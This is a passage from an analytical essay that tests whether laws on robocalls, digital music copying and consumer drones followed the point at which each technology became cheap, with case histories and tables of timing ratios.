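Complaints about robocalls were already rising quickly after the first new rules. People reported more than 1.2 million fraudulent robocalls in the first half of 2012, 29% more than a year earlier. Congress passed the TRACED Act in the year with the most robocalls of any in the table. This timing fits a response to mass use better than a response to a new invention.

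The effect of the TRACED Act is hard to see in these numbers. The sharp drop in 2020 came while the pandemic was closing call centres, and before most authentication began. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* describes five years of totals between about 50 and 55 billion. The most recent twelve-month total is lower, and YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) describes it as continuing the lowest run since November 2022. But ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) reports that the monthly count rose again in July 2026, to 4.35 billion, or about 139 million a day, and that telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49% of it. That daily figure is about 20 times the Senate committee's estimate of how many people the machines reached each day in 1991.

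Complaints and calls don't always move together. KSL's *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines* reports that complaints rose by about 26% in 2025, but YouMail's call total for that year fell slightly. The number of complaints also depends on how many people think filing one is worthwhile.

### How phone companies authenticate a number

The authentication system is named STIR/SHAKEN after two sets of technical standards. It attaches a digital signature to a call so the recipient's phone company can check who vouched for the number.

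1. A caller places a call, and the caller's phone company receives it along with the number the caller wants to display.
2. The company grades the call. An A means that it knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. A B means that it knows only the customer. A C means that it knows only where the call entered its network.
3. The company writes the grade, both phone numbers and the time into a short digital record, and signs the record with a secret key.
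4. The record travels with the call from one network to the next.
5. The recipient's phone company uses a public certificate to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the record.
6. It then decides whether to connect the call, label it or block it.

Older phone networks break this chain at the fourth step. They send calls over dedicated circuits instead of the internet, and their signalling has no place for the record, so the signature usually disappears if a call crosses even one of them.

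Calls from abroad are a problem at the second step because a foreign phone company generally has no certificate that the American system accepts. The first American company to handle the call has to sign it instead. That company often knows only which foreign network sent the call, so it can give the call no more than a C. Blocking every such call would also stop calls from relatives, hotels and foreign offices.

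A scammer who rents a real number can earn an A grade, and a careless phone company can give one to a spoofed call, so the grade doesn't measure honesty either. The system mainly makes callers easier to trace, which raises the chance of punishment but does little to raise the price of a call.

### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told Democrats to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording with a commercial voice-cloning service. The magician told reporters that making it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Kramer made the calls appear to come from the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that put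 the calls on the network, gave them an A-level attestation, the highest caller-ID rating, which certifies that the caller has the right to use the number shown.

On 8 February, 18 days after the calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the 1991 Act. It fined Kramer $6 million that September, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was only a straw poll, because the national party had not approved its date. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count. Kramer said he would not pay the FCC's fine.

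The low cost explains how one consultant could do this, but not why the FCC responded within 18 days, since cheap voice cloning had been available to the public for about a year. The call better explains the timing, though the FCC had opened its inquiry about two months earlier, and 26 state attorneys general had urged it to adopt this reading of the Act days before the call. The FCC was probably already heading towards this ruling, and the scandal brought it forward.

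The FCC could act quickly in 2024 because it only had to interpret decades-old statutory wording. When the problem was diallers, there was no statute to interpret, and almost fourteen years passed between the FCC's first inquiry and the 1991 Act. The speed in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that regulators have become more alert to falling prices.

The ruling also added little in this case. Kramer's message was a recording, so the 1991 Act's term "prerecorded voice" already covered it, whether the voice came from a computer or a human impressionist. The FCC fined him under the 2010 spoofing law. The ruling matters more for AI systems that hold live conversations, because nothing is recorded in advance.

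### Courts and carriers in 2025 and 2026

A Supreme Court decision soon made the AI ruling less secure. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (June 2025), the Court held 6–3 that trial judges hearing private lawsuits under the 1991 Act need not follow the FCC's interpretation of it. Judges could now decide for themselves whether a cloned voice is "artificial". Most would probably agree with the FCC, since a cloned voice fits the ordinary meaning of the word. Five months earlier, a federal appeals court had struck down an FCC rule that would have required consumers' separate consent for each seller's marketing robocalls.

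The FCC has put more pressure on phone companies. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 of them from a database of firms that have filed plans against robocalls. Other companies must refuse calls that come directly from a firm not in the database. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers. The FCC cited Chinese cyber espionage as well as scam calls, so cheap dialling can't fully explain that vote.

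Members of Congress reintroduced the QUIET Act in 2025. The bill would require callers to disclose an AI voice and would double the penalties for using one to impersonate somebody. All fifty states were pressing the FCC for stronger rules by July 2026, according to Megaw.

### The dates and the verdict

We date the dialler, internet calling and voice cloning separately below. The years when each was first demonstrated and when its cost collapsed are approximate. We count Adobe's 2016 demonstration of voice cloning as the first public one.

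| | Automatic dialler | Internet calling | Cloned voice in calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 1976 | 1995 | 2016 |
| Cost collapse | 1988 | 2008 | 2023 |
| First law | 1978, five state statutes | 2009, FTC rule | 2024, FCC ruling |
| Main law | 1991, federal statute | 2019, federal statute | 2024, same ruling |
| Timing ratio, first law | 0.17 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Timing ratio, main law | 1.25 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

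The date of the dialler's price collapse is the least certain, because no price from the 1970s confirms that the cost of a machine fell tenfold. Moving the date two years either way leaves the main law's ratio between 1.1 and 1.5. The same test gives 1.6 to 2.2 for internet calling. Ratios that were 1.1 before the date was moved are too close to 1 to be conclusive, since a collapse two years later would put them below 1.

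Robocalls therefore support the weak form of the claim for both main statutes, while the five state laws of 1978 contradict it. The strong form also has some support. Diallers made about as many calls a day in 1977 as in 1991, but Congress passed a law only after they had become cheap and common, and it cited lower costs as part of its reason. Price was not the only obstacle to regulation. When the FCC declined to regulate diallers in the 1980s, its chief of enforcement said the agency was worried about restricting callers' freedom of speech, a concern that did not depend on the price of diallers.

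## Did copyright law wait for Napster?

Napster, a free program for finding and copying songs on other people's computers, appeared in June 1999. By then Congress had passed three laws on digital copying, in 1992, 1997 and 1998. Record companies did not start suing ordinary users in large numbers until 2003. The gap between legislation and enforcement was much longer here than it was for robocalls.

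### A law for a recorder few people bought

People copied music at home long before they had computers, but a cassette copy sounded worse than the original, and a copy of that copy sounded worse still. In Surden's terms, tape hiss was a structural constraint on piracy. Digital audio tape (DAT), which went on sale in Japan in 1987, removed that constraint, because digital copies lose almost nothing from one generation to the next.

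Members of Congress introduced two bills on digital audio tape (DAT) in February and March 1987, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* (1992). The bills would have required recorders to contain a copy-blocking system from CBS Records that removed part of the sound. Government tests found that the system harmed the music, sometimes failed to block copying and was easy to get around. Its replacement let owners make unlimited copies of a disc they had bought, but marked each copy so that another recorder would not copy it.

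Record companies and electronics makers agreed on the new system in 1989. Songwriters and music publishers held out for royalties and sued Sony in 1990. A deal in 1991 gave the music industry 2% of each recorder's wholesale price, up to $8 for an ordinary machine, and 3% of the price of blank tapes and discs. Congress enacted the deal as the *Audio Home Recording Act* (1992), which also protected consumers from copyright suits over noncommercial home taping.

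Hardly anyone in the United States could make such copies when the industry pressed for the law. The Los Angeles Times' *Record Industry Decries Sales of DAT Recorders* (1990) reported that Sony expected to sell 70,000 DAT recorders in its first year, while Americans had bought more than 20 million cassette recorders the year before. A rival planned to charge at least $1,200 for its machine. "There isn't even a market yet," said a Time Warner executive, who wanted the law passed first.

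The industry's campaign was one reason the machines stayed expensive. The Los Angeles Times' *Digital Electronics Makers Will Pay Royalties* (1991) put the typical price at about $800 and said that the publishers' lawsuit and a lack of prerecorded tapes had kept prices high. This is a problem for the timing ratio, because if the threat of a law keeps a technology expensive, a low ratio is partly a result of that threat. DAT might have failed anyway, since a competing digital recorder could also play people's old cassettes.

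Congress had foreseen perfect copies, but not that computers would become the most important machines for making them. The Act exempted computers because copying music was not their main purpose. In 1998 record companies sued the maker of the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of music copied from a computer, and lost. Judge O'Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, wrote that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole".

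### The student who made no money

In April 1994 the U.S. Attorney's Office (1994) in Boston announced charges against David LaMacchia, a 20-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For about six weeks, he had run a computer bulletin board where users copied commercial software without paying. Prosecutors alleged losses of more than $1 million but, according to the opinion in *U.S. v. LaMacchia*, did not allege that he gained anything himself.

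Criminal copyright law covered only people who infringed for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so prosecutors had charged LaMacchia with wire fraud. A judge dismissed the case in December 1994. He ruled that Congress had never meant the wire fraud statute to protect copyrights and that it was up to Congress to change the law.

Congress did so three years later with the *No Electronic Theft (NET) Act* (1997), which made it a crime to wilfully copy or distribute works with a total retail value of more than $1,000 within 180 days, even for no money. Sixty-seven albums at $15 each would exceed that threshold.

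Twenty months before Napster appeared, the House Judiciary Committee's *No Electronic Theft (NET) Act* (1997) warned that a compression technique called MP3 now let people send large volumes of CD-quality music over the internet. The committee expected piracy to grow as internet use passed 200 million people by the turn of the century. Software companies had the most cause for complaint at the time, and the committee put their annual losses in the United States at $2.3 billion.

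Few prosecutions followed, and the Congressional Budget Office had predicted only "several additional" cases a year. The first person convicted under the Act was Jeffrey Levy, a University of Oregon student who had posted music, films and software on a website. He was convicted in August 1999 and received two years' probation.

### A 1998 law with origins in 1993

The *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (1998) bans breaking digital locks, such as passwords and encryption, that control access to copyrighted works. It also bans tools made mainly for breaking them. A separate part protects internet companies from liability for what their customers post if they remove infringing material after a complaint. Lawmakers later adapted this procedure for intimate images. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998* (1998) argued that without protection from "massive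 piracy", copyright owners would hesitate to put their works online.

Work on the law began in February 1993, when the Clinton administration set up a task force on digital networks. Its copyright group recommended changes in 1995, and members of Congress introduced matching bills that September. The bills stalled, largely because copyright owners and internet companies could not agree who should be liable for users' infringement. A treaty conference in Geneva in 1996 added international obligations, and three months of talks in early 1998 produced a compromise. The Act's timing therefore depended more on bargaining between industries than on any change in the cost of copying.

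Almost nobody could copy music over the internet in 1993, but by the time the Act passed, MP3 was no longer just for specialists. By July 1998, people had downloaded Winamp, a popular MP3 player for computers, about three million times, though some of those were repeat downloads and many people played only files made from their own CDs.

### How copying a song became cheap

A four-minute song takes up about 42 megabytes on a CD. MP3 encoding discards sounds that listeners are unlikely to notice, often because louder sounds mask them, and stores the rest compactly. At a common quality setting, the same song takes up 3.8 megabytes, about an eleventh of the space.

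*The mp3 History*, a timeline from Fraunhofer IIS, the German institute that led the format's development, dates the standard to 1992–93 and the institute's first encoder for home computers to 1995. The institute began selling its software online in 1996. Soon afterwards, an Australian student bought it with a stolen credit card number and made it available worldwide for free.

Smaller files, faster connections and cheaper disks multiplied one another's effects. The disk prices below are rough, because they fell quickly within each year.

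| | About 1995 | About 2000, by modem | About 2000, by cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| File for a four-minute song | 42 MB, uncompressed | 3.8 MB, MP3 | 3.8 MB, MP3 |
| Connection speed (kilobits per second) | 28.8 | 56 | 1,000 |
| Download time | 3 hours 16 minutes | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Disk price per gigabyte | $500 | $15 | $15 |
| Disk space for the song | $21 | 6 cents | 6 cents |

Connection charges added to the cost. In 1995 America Online, a large internet provider, charged $2.95 for each hour beyond a small monthly allowance, so downloading the uncompressed song cost about $10. With the disk space, the total was $31, roughly twice the price of the whole album in a shop. By 2000 most people paid a flat monthly fee, so one more song cost them about 6 cents. Someone already using MP3 in 1995 would have paid about $2.80, so even for them the cost fell far more than tenfold.

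Most of that fall had probably happened by 1997, because flat fees spread in late 1996. But people still had to find the song. In 1999, O'Scannlain noted that the record companies said they could barely keep up with pirate websites, while others said that illicit files were hard to find and download anywhere. Suppose a search took half an hour and succeeded one time in three. With time valued at $10 an hour, each song cost $15 in time. If Napster cut the search to three minutes and found the song nine times in ten, that cost fell to 56 cents. Because the definition of a cost collapse includes time and skill, 1999 is the better date, though 1997 is defensible if only money counts.

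### How Napster found a song

The Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the appeals court ruling on the service, describes the process in detail.

1. A user installed Napster's free software and put MP3 files in a folder to share.
2. When the user logged in, the software sent the names of those files to Napster's servers. The music itself stayed on the user's computer.
3. The servers added the names to an index of files available at that moment. When a user logged off, that user's files disappeared from the index.
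4. Someone else typed in a song title or an artist, and a server searched the index for matching names.
5. The server sent the searcher's computer the internet address of a computer that held the file.
6. The two computers connected directly and copied the song.

Music downloading spread quickly. Pew Research Center's *Pew Internet Project Survey Shows 13 Million Music "Freeloaders" on the Internet* (2000) estimated, from a survey of internet users in April 2000, ten months after Napster's launch, that 13 million Americans had downloaded free music they did not own in another form. By February 2001, close to 30 million adults had downloaded music of some kind, according to Pew's *The Music Downloading Deluge* (2001).

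Record companies sued Napster in December 1999, about six months after it launched, arguing that it was liable for helping its users infringe copyright. Evidence in the case suggested that as much as 87% of the files on the service might be under copyright. A judge ordered Napster to stop in July 2000, and the Ninth Circuit upheld most of her reasoning in February 2001. Users found files through an index on Napster's servers, so a court could control the whole network by controlling Napster. When Napster switched off its servers in July 2001, nobody could search for files through it any more.

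### Networks without a central index

Gnutella, released in 2000, had no central index. Each computer sent a search to its neighbours, which passed it on to theirs, for a limited number of steps. If every computer had four connections and a search travelled seven steps without reaching any computer twice, it would reach 4,372 of them. Gnutella's search was slower and less complete than Napster's. Pew Research Center reported in September 2000 that 54% of music downloaders had used Napster and 7% had used Gnutella.

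Kazaa and Grokster improved on this with "supernodes", fast computers belonging to ordinary users that temporarily indexed files for the machines around them. A search went from one supernode to another, so it reached many more files with much less traffic. The companies that supplied the software did not run the index and could not remove a song from it.

That difference protected them for a while. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the suppliers of Grokster and Morpheus, a similar program, were not liable for users' infringement, even though the plaintiffs alleged that 90% of the files exchanged were infringing, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in June 2005. It held that a company is liable if it distributes a tool with the aim of promoting infringement, and it pointed to evidence that both suppliers had tried to attract former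 Napster users.

Grokster shut down that November and agreed to a $50 million judgment. The copies of its software already on people's computers still worked.

### Suing the users

Record companies began suing individuals before the Supreme Court ruled. In April 2003 a trial judge found for the suppliers of Grokster and Morpheus, and on 8 September the companies sued 261 people who shared large numbers of songs. By the end of 2008, when they announced that they would stop bringing new mass suits, they had targeted about 35,000 people. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, who went to trial, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs.

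The typical downloader faced little risk. About 35 million American adults were downloading music in the spring of 2003, so roughly one in a thousand was sued over the next five years. At an average settlement of $4,000, the expected penalty was $4, about the price of four songs from a legal online store. Frightening headlines probably made the risk feel much larger.

France tried frequent warnings instead. Its 2009 law created an agency, Hadopi, that sent an email after a first detected infringement and a registered letter after a second. A third could lead to a court case, with a fine of up to €1,500 and loss of internet access for up to a month. France's Constitutional Council had struck down an earlier version because it let the agency disconnect people without a judge. The first emails went out in October 2010, and the government abolished disconnection as a penalty for this offence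 in 2013. In its first decade the agency cost about €82 million, while courts imposed about €87,000 in fines.

### Did people share less?

The Napster case did not deter users. In August 2000, Ipsos (2000) found that 75% of American adults knew about it. Over the next six months, according to ClickZ's *Music Downloads Surpass Retail Purchases*, the number of adults downloading music on a given day doubled to more than 6 million. The case may even have advertised the service. But the case threatened only the company, so it provides little evidence about whether threats to users would deter them.

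Lawsuits against users had some effect. In Pew's surveys, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in the spring of 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, though some people may have stopped admitting it. *Is P2P Dying or Just Hiding?* (Karagiannis et al., 2004) measured internet traffic and found no decline in file sharing. *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (Bhattacharjee et al., 2006) avoided the problem of dishonest answers by tracking the files that individual users offered online. It found that most users offered fewer files after the legal threats, but plenty of music remained available.

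A 2009 Swedish law that made it easier for copyright owners to identify file sharers provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and Music Sales*, estimated that internet traffic fell by 16% when the law took effect. Most of the drop had reversed after six months, probably because few people faced legal action.

Studies of the French law reached different conclusions. Danaher and colleagues (2014) compared actual purchases on Apple's iTunes store in France with those in other European countries and estimated that the law raised French song sales by 22.5%. The increase began as people heard about the law, before the agency had sent any warnings, but the comparison can't rule out the effect of some other change in France at the same time. Arnold and colleagues (2014) surveyed about 2,000 French internet users and found no deterrent effect on piracy.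 The survey covered piracy directly but relied on people's own accounts. Together with the Swedish result, these studies suggest that a new threat can reduce copying for a while and that the effect fades when enforcement is weak.

Licensed services gave people another reason to stop pirating music. Apple began selling songs for 99 cents in the United States in April 2003. Spotify launched in Europe in 2008 and offered millions of songs, either free with advertising or for a monthly fee. *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2015) found that Spotify reduced both piracy and paid downloads. It estimated that 137 streams replaced one sale. At its figure of 0.7 cents a stream, those streams brought in 96 cents, compared with 82 cents from the lost sale. Record companies could therefore compete with free copies without losing money on the customers who switched.

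### An industry that could act early

Record companies had a reason and the means to act early. According to O'Scannlain, roughly half a dozen of them accounted for about 90% of music distribution in the United States. American music sales were about $6.2 billion a year in 1990, so each had on average nearly $1 billion a year at stake. This fits Olson's point about small groups with large stakes. The music industry had bills before Congress the year DAT went on sale, whereas people annoyed by automatic diallers waited about 15 years for a federal law.

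The industry also helped write the laws. The 1992 Act began as a private agreement, and the bill came with a 37-page technical specification for recorders. At the House hearing on the 1997 Act, all eight witnesses represented government bodies, companies or trade associations, and none represented internet users.

Organised industries did not always get laws quickly. The 1992 Act took more than five years because electronics makers opposed the record companies, and then music publishers rejected the compromise between them. The 1998 Act took three years from the first bills because telephone and internet companies were powerful enough to block them. When a law threatened another industry, its timing depended on when the two sides reached a deal.

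### The dates and the verdict

Digital tape and online copying need separate dates. The first public demonstration of online music copying is hard to date, but 1993 is a reasonable choice because the Internet Underground Music Archive began offering songs by unsigned bands that year.

| | Digital tape | Songs online |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 1987 | 1993 |
| Cost collapse | None by 2005, when Sony stopped making recorders | 1999 |
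| Mass access | Never | 1999, possibly 1998 |
| First law | 1992 | 1997 |
| Main law | 1992 | 1998 |
| First enforcement against suppliers | 1990, publishers' suit against Sony | By 1998, suits against pirate websites and the Rio's maker |
| First enforcement against ordinary users | None | 1999, one conviction; 2003, mass lawsuits |
| Timing ratio, first law | Below 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Timing ratio, main law | Below 0.28 | 0.83 |
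| Timing ratio, mass lawsuits | – | 1.67 |

The 1992 Act clearly came before cheap copying. The timing of the two internet laws is less certain. If copying costs collapsed in 1997, the ratios for the 1997 and 1998 Acts rise to 1.0 and 1.25 respectively. If they collapsed in 2001, the ratios fall to 0.5 and 0.63. The laws' drafting histories are better evidence than the ratios. Congress passed the 1997 Act in response to a prosecution that failed in 1994, and it was already considering the core of the 1998 Act in 1995, when downloading a song could cost more than buying the album.

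American copyright legislation therefore counts against the weak form of the claim. Lawmakers did care about falling costs, but they acted on an industry's forecast that copying would become cheap, and that industry could afford to make its case early. Mass enforcement against users supports the weak form, since its ratio stays above 1 when the collapse date moves two years either way. Price was not the only cause of that enforcement, though. Copying had been cheap for about four years when the mass lawsuits began, and record companies filed them less than five months after a judge ruled that the suppliers of Grokster and Morpheus were not liable.

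## Did drone rules follow the cheap quadcopter?

Small remote-controlled aircraft existed for decades before binding US rules addressed them by name. Hobbyists flew radio-controlled models at the national championships in 1937, and the armed forces used thousands of pilotless planes as gunnery targets during the Second World War.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, gave hobbyists only voluntary guidance. The hobby website Airplanes and Rockets reproduces guidance from 1972 that already had a 400-foot height limit. The FAA's one-page *Model Aircraft Operating Standards* (1981) asked modellers to stay below 400 feet, keep away from schools and hospitals, and give way to full-size aircraft. The FAA later explained that the level of risk had guided its oversight of model aircraft.

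The risk stayed low partly because model aircraft were hard to fly, which was a structural constraint in Surden's terms. Beginners usually needed months of practice and crashed often, so many learned at club airfields, where experienced members also taught them the safety rules. The main US association of modellers had roughly 140,000 members around 2010.

### How flying became cheap and easy

A quadcopter has four propellers, two turning clockwise and two anticlockwise. It has few moving parts, but a person can't keep it level by adjusting four motors by hand. A small computer does it instead:

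1. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure how the aircraft is turning and tilting, hundreds of times a second.
2. The computer compares those readings with the position the pilot has asked for.
3. It speeds up some motors and slows others to correct the difference.
4. If the pilot lets go of the controls, a satellite receiver detects any drift and the computer steers the aircraft back.

The sensors became cheap because smartphone makers bought them by the hundred million, and satellite receivers fell in price for the same reason. Lithium batteries also became light and powerful enough to keep a small aircraft up for ten minutes or more.

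The approximate launch prices below show what this did for buyers.

| Year | Aircraft | Price | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Draganflyer X6 | $15,000 | Sold mainly to professionals, such as police and surveyors |
| 2010 | Parrot AR.Drone | $299 | Flown from a phone at short range, with no satellite positioning |
| 2013 | DJI Phantom | $679 | Ready to fly, but needed a camera costing about $300 |
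| 2017 | DJI Spark | $499 | Camera included |
| 2024 | DJI Neo | $199 | Camera included, takes off from the hand |

A ready-made aircraft for steady aerial video cost about $15,000 in 2008 and $1,000 in 2013. The price collapse therefore dates to 2013, when the Chinese company DJI launched the Phantom.

The cost of usable video fell less for people who built their own drones. Suppose a kit and camera cost $1,000 in 2010, took 100 hours to assemble and master, and half the people who tried failed. With time valued at $20 an hour, each attempt cost $3,000, or $6,000 per success. With a Phantom, two hours of practice and a 90% success rate, the cost per success was about $1,160. On these assumptions, the cost did not fall tenfold until the Spark in 2017.

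In *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015), the FAA estimated that American hobbyists flew 200,000 small drones in 2014, and it expected sales of 1.6 million in 2015. Mass access in the United States therefore came in 2015.

### Businesses needed permission from the start

The FAA effectively banned commercial drone flights in 2007, six years before the Phantom. Its *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007) announced that nobody could fly an unmanned aircraft without specific authority. The 1981 guidance gave that authority to hobbyists but not to businesses. A company could apply for an experimental certificate, but the FAA had issued only five, and their holders could not fly for payment.

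The FAA acted before there were any cheap quadcopters, so they can't explain the timing. The agency pointed to rapid growth in the number and uses of unmanned aircraft, driven largely by the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the military was buying expensive machines. More than 700 were in use in Iraq alone. The FAA also knew that some companies were relying on its guidance for hobbyists to justify commercial flights. It didn't need a new statute to stop them, because aviation law forbids flights without the right certificates. The FAA only had to announce that this requirement covered drones.

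Congress first dealt with drones at length in February 2012, mostly to allow more of them. It told the FAA to open the airspace to civilian drones by September 2015 and to set up six test ranges. At the request of model flyers, it also barred the agency from making new rules for model aircraft that hobbyists flew safely under a club's guidelines. Congress thus made hobby drones harder to regulate, less than a year before the Phantom went on sale.

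Some politicians were already worried about surveillance. *Pilotless Drones* (Elias, 2012), a briefing for Congress, described privacy as a significant new issue. In 2013, Florida, Idaho and several other states restricted police use of drones, although few police forces had any. These laws were anticipatory, like the first state laws on automatic diallers.

### The Pirker case

The FAA did little to enforce its ban until 2013. That June it ordered Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, to pay $10,000 for a flight over the University of Virginia in October 2011. Someone had paid him to film the campus using a remote-controlled foam aircraft. The FAA alleged that he flew it as low as 10 feet and as high as 1,500 feet, steered it through a tunnel with moving cars in it, and made a pedestrian jump out of the way.

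Pirker argued that a model was not an "aircraft" under the safety rules. In March 2014 an administrative law judge agreed, partly because the FAA's reading would cover a paper plane. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals in such cases, reversed that decision in November. The NTSB's *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014) explains that Congress defined an aircraft in 1958 as any flying contrivance "now known or hereafter invented", with no exception for small or unmanned ones. Pirker settled two months later for $1,100 without admitting fault.

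The ruling confirmed that the FAA could punish reckless drone pilots under existing law. The Board did not decide whether the 2007 ban on business flights was valid. Meanwhile, the FAA had started to lift the ban case by case. It gave film companies the first exemptions in September 2014 and had granted more than 5,000 by the summer of 2016.

### Registration in time for Christmas

A statute required aircraft to be registered, but the FAA had long chosen not to apply it to hobbyists. In October 2015 it announced that it would start. It published the rule on 16 December, and the rule took effect five days later, without the usual public comment on a proposed rule. Owners of drones weighing more than 250 grams and less than 55 pounds had to pay $5, give their name and address, and mark their drones with a registration number.

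The FAA justified the hurry with sales figures. It expected about 800,000 of the year's 1.6 million drones to be sold in the last three months, many to people who knew nothing about aviation. Like the lawmakers behind the 1991 robocall statute, officials also cited low cost, observing that small drones "may cost very little, making them widely accessible".

Reports of dangerous drone flights had also risen, from 238 in 2014 to 1,133 in the first eleven months of 2015, but the number of drones had grown about as fast. If 800,000 new drones joined the previous year's 200,000 by the end of September, there was roughly one report per thousand drones in both years. This calculation is crude, because many of those drones flew for only part of 2015 and not every sighting was confirmed. But it suggests that the danger grew because more people were flying drones, rather than because each drone had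 become more dangerous.

The 250-gram threshold came from an FAA task force, which multiplied five estimates to find the chance that a small drone would kill someone in an hour of flight:

**crashes per hour × people per square metre × share of people outdoors × area of a person's head and shoulders × chance that a blow is fatal**

The estimate assumes one crash per 100 flight hours over a city with 10,000 people per square mile. It also assumes that 20% of them are outdoors, that each exposes 0.02 square metres to a falling drone, and that 30% of those hit die. This gives about one death per 21 million flight hours. If 10,000 people each fly for 20 hours a year, about one person dies per century. If a million people do, about one dies per year. A regulator who cares about total deaths can therefore reasonably ignore a drone when few people fly it and require registration when many do, even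 if the drone hasn't changed.

The forecasts behind the rule were poor. The FAA expected commercial drone sales to reach nearly 11 million a year by 2020, about 40% of all drone sales, which implies about 16 million hobby drones. Yet at the agency's own growth rate of 23% a year, hobby sales would rise from 1.9 million in 2016 to only 4.3 million in 2020. By the end of 2020, Americans had registered about half a million commercial drones. But the agency had good evidence of the sales boom in 2015, which was enough to justify acting then.

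### Rules for hobbyists and businesses

John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist, petitioned against the registration rule on Christmas Eve 2015 in *Taylor v. FAA* (2015), arguing that it violated the 2012 ban on new rules for model aircraft. A federal appeals court agreed in May 2017 and struck down the rule for hobbyists. More than 800,000 of them had already registered. Congress restored registration that December. In October 2018, Congress repealed the 2012 ban and required recreational pilots to pass a safety test, stay below 400 feet in most places and get permission to fly near major airports.

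Businesses got general rules in 2016, known as Part 107. These let anyone who passed a written test fly a drone of less than 55 pounds for work, in daylight, below 400 feet and within sight. The FAA had set up a committee in 2008 to advise on such rules, so they took eight years, compared with two months for registration. Part 107 set most of the limits on commercial flights, but it mainly loosened the restrictions on businesses. Cheap drones had multiplied the number of firms that wanted permission, and handling their requests one at a time was becoming impractical.

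At the end of 2020, the FAA issued a rule adding Remote ID, a kind of electronic number plate. Most registered drones must now broadcast an identification number, their position and the location of the pilot or take-off point. Anyone nearby can receive the signal on a phone, and the police can match the number to an owner. The FAA began full enforcement in March 2024.

The European Union followed a similar schedule. Until 2018 it let member states regulate drones lighter than 150 kilograms, and some did, including France from 2012. It adopted common rules in 2019 and applied them from 31 December 2020. Low-risk flights need no prior approval if the drone stays in sight and below 120 metres. Operators must register if the drone weighs 250 grams or more, or if it carries a camera and is not a toy. Manufacturers noticed the shared 250-gram threshold, and in 2019 DJI began selling a camera drone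 that weighed 249 grams.

### Did Gatwick change the law?

Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, closed its runway on the evening of 19 December 2018 after staff reported drones nearby. Further sightings kept it shut for most of the next day and a half. The closure disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. The police never found a culprit, and no verified photograph of a drone has emerged, so some or all of the sightings may have been mistaken.

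Even the Gatwick closure, the event most likely to have prompted drone law, came after Britain had passed its main rules. It had banned flights within a kilometre of airports in July 2018, and had passed the law that would require registration and an online test from November 2019. European officials had published their draft rules in February 2018. The British government had also finished consulting on a wider airport zone, which it extended to about five kilometres in March 2019, less than three months after the closure. Gatwick probably sped up that extension. New police powers took until 2021.

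American scares had similarly modest effects. A drone crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015, and the FAA published its proposal for Part 107 four weeks later, but the agency had been working on it for years. That June, a drone over a California wildfire grounded four firefighting aircraft. The FAA used both incidents to justify drone registration, but it timed the rule for the Christmas sales.

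### Powers to disable drones

The broad definition of an aircraft protects drones as well as restricting them. Shooting down a drone may be the same federal crime as sabotaging an airliner, and jamming a drone's radio link is usually illegal too, so even police officers needed an exemption from Congress to do either.

The US military got the power to counter drones in 2016, when Islamic State fighters were starting to drop grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in Iraq. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security got similar powers in October 2018, two months before drone sightings closed Gatwick Airport. State and local police followed in December 2025, when Congress included them in the annual defence act as cities prepared to host the World Cup. All of these powers came after drones became cheap, and the threat came largely from models that anyone could buy.

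### Foreign drones and longer flights

The newest American limits depend on where a drone was made. On 22 December 2025 the FCC, which must approve most devices that contain a radio, stopped authorising new models of foreign-made drones. Shops can still sell models approved before then. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) cites the risk of spying, data theft and attacks on crowds, as well as the need for an American drone industry. *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that observers widely saw the measure as aimed at DJI and other Chinese makers.

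The FCC has since loosened the ban in some ways and moved to tighten it in others. It exempted toy drones in June 2026. In July it proposed to stop imports and sales of some approved equipment from nine companies, although owners could keep flying what they had (sUAS News, *Rupprecht Law*, 2026). That month it also extended other exceptions to 2028 and asked for views on banning sales of foreign "military-grade" drones (Edwards, *FCC Extends Drone Exceptions, Seeks Comment on Foreign Military-Grade Drone Ban*, 2026). DJI is separately fighting its place on a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support China's military, and in August an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the matter (Godoy and Freifeld, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*, 2026).

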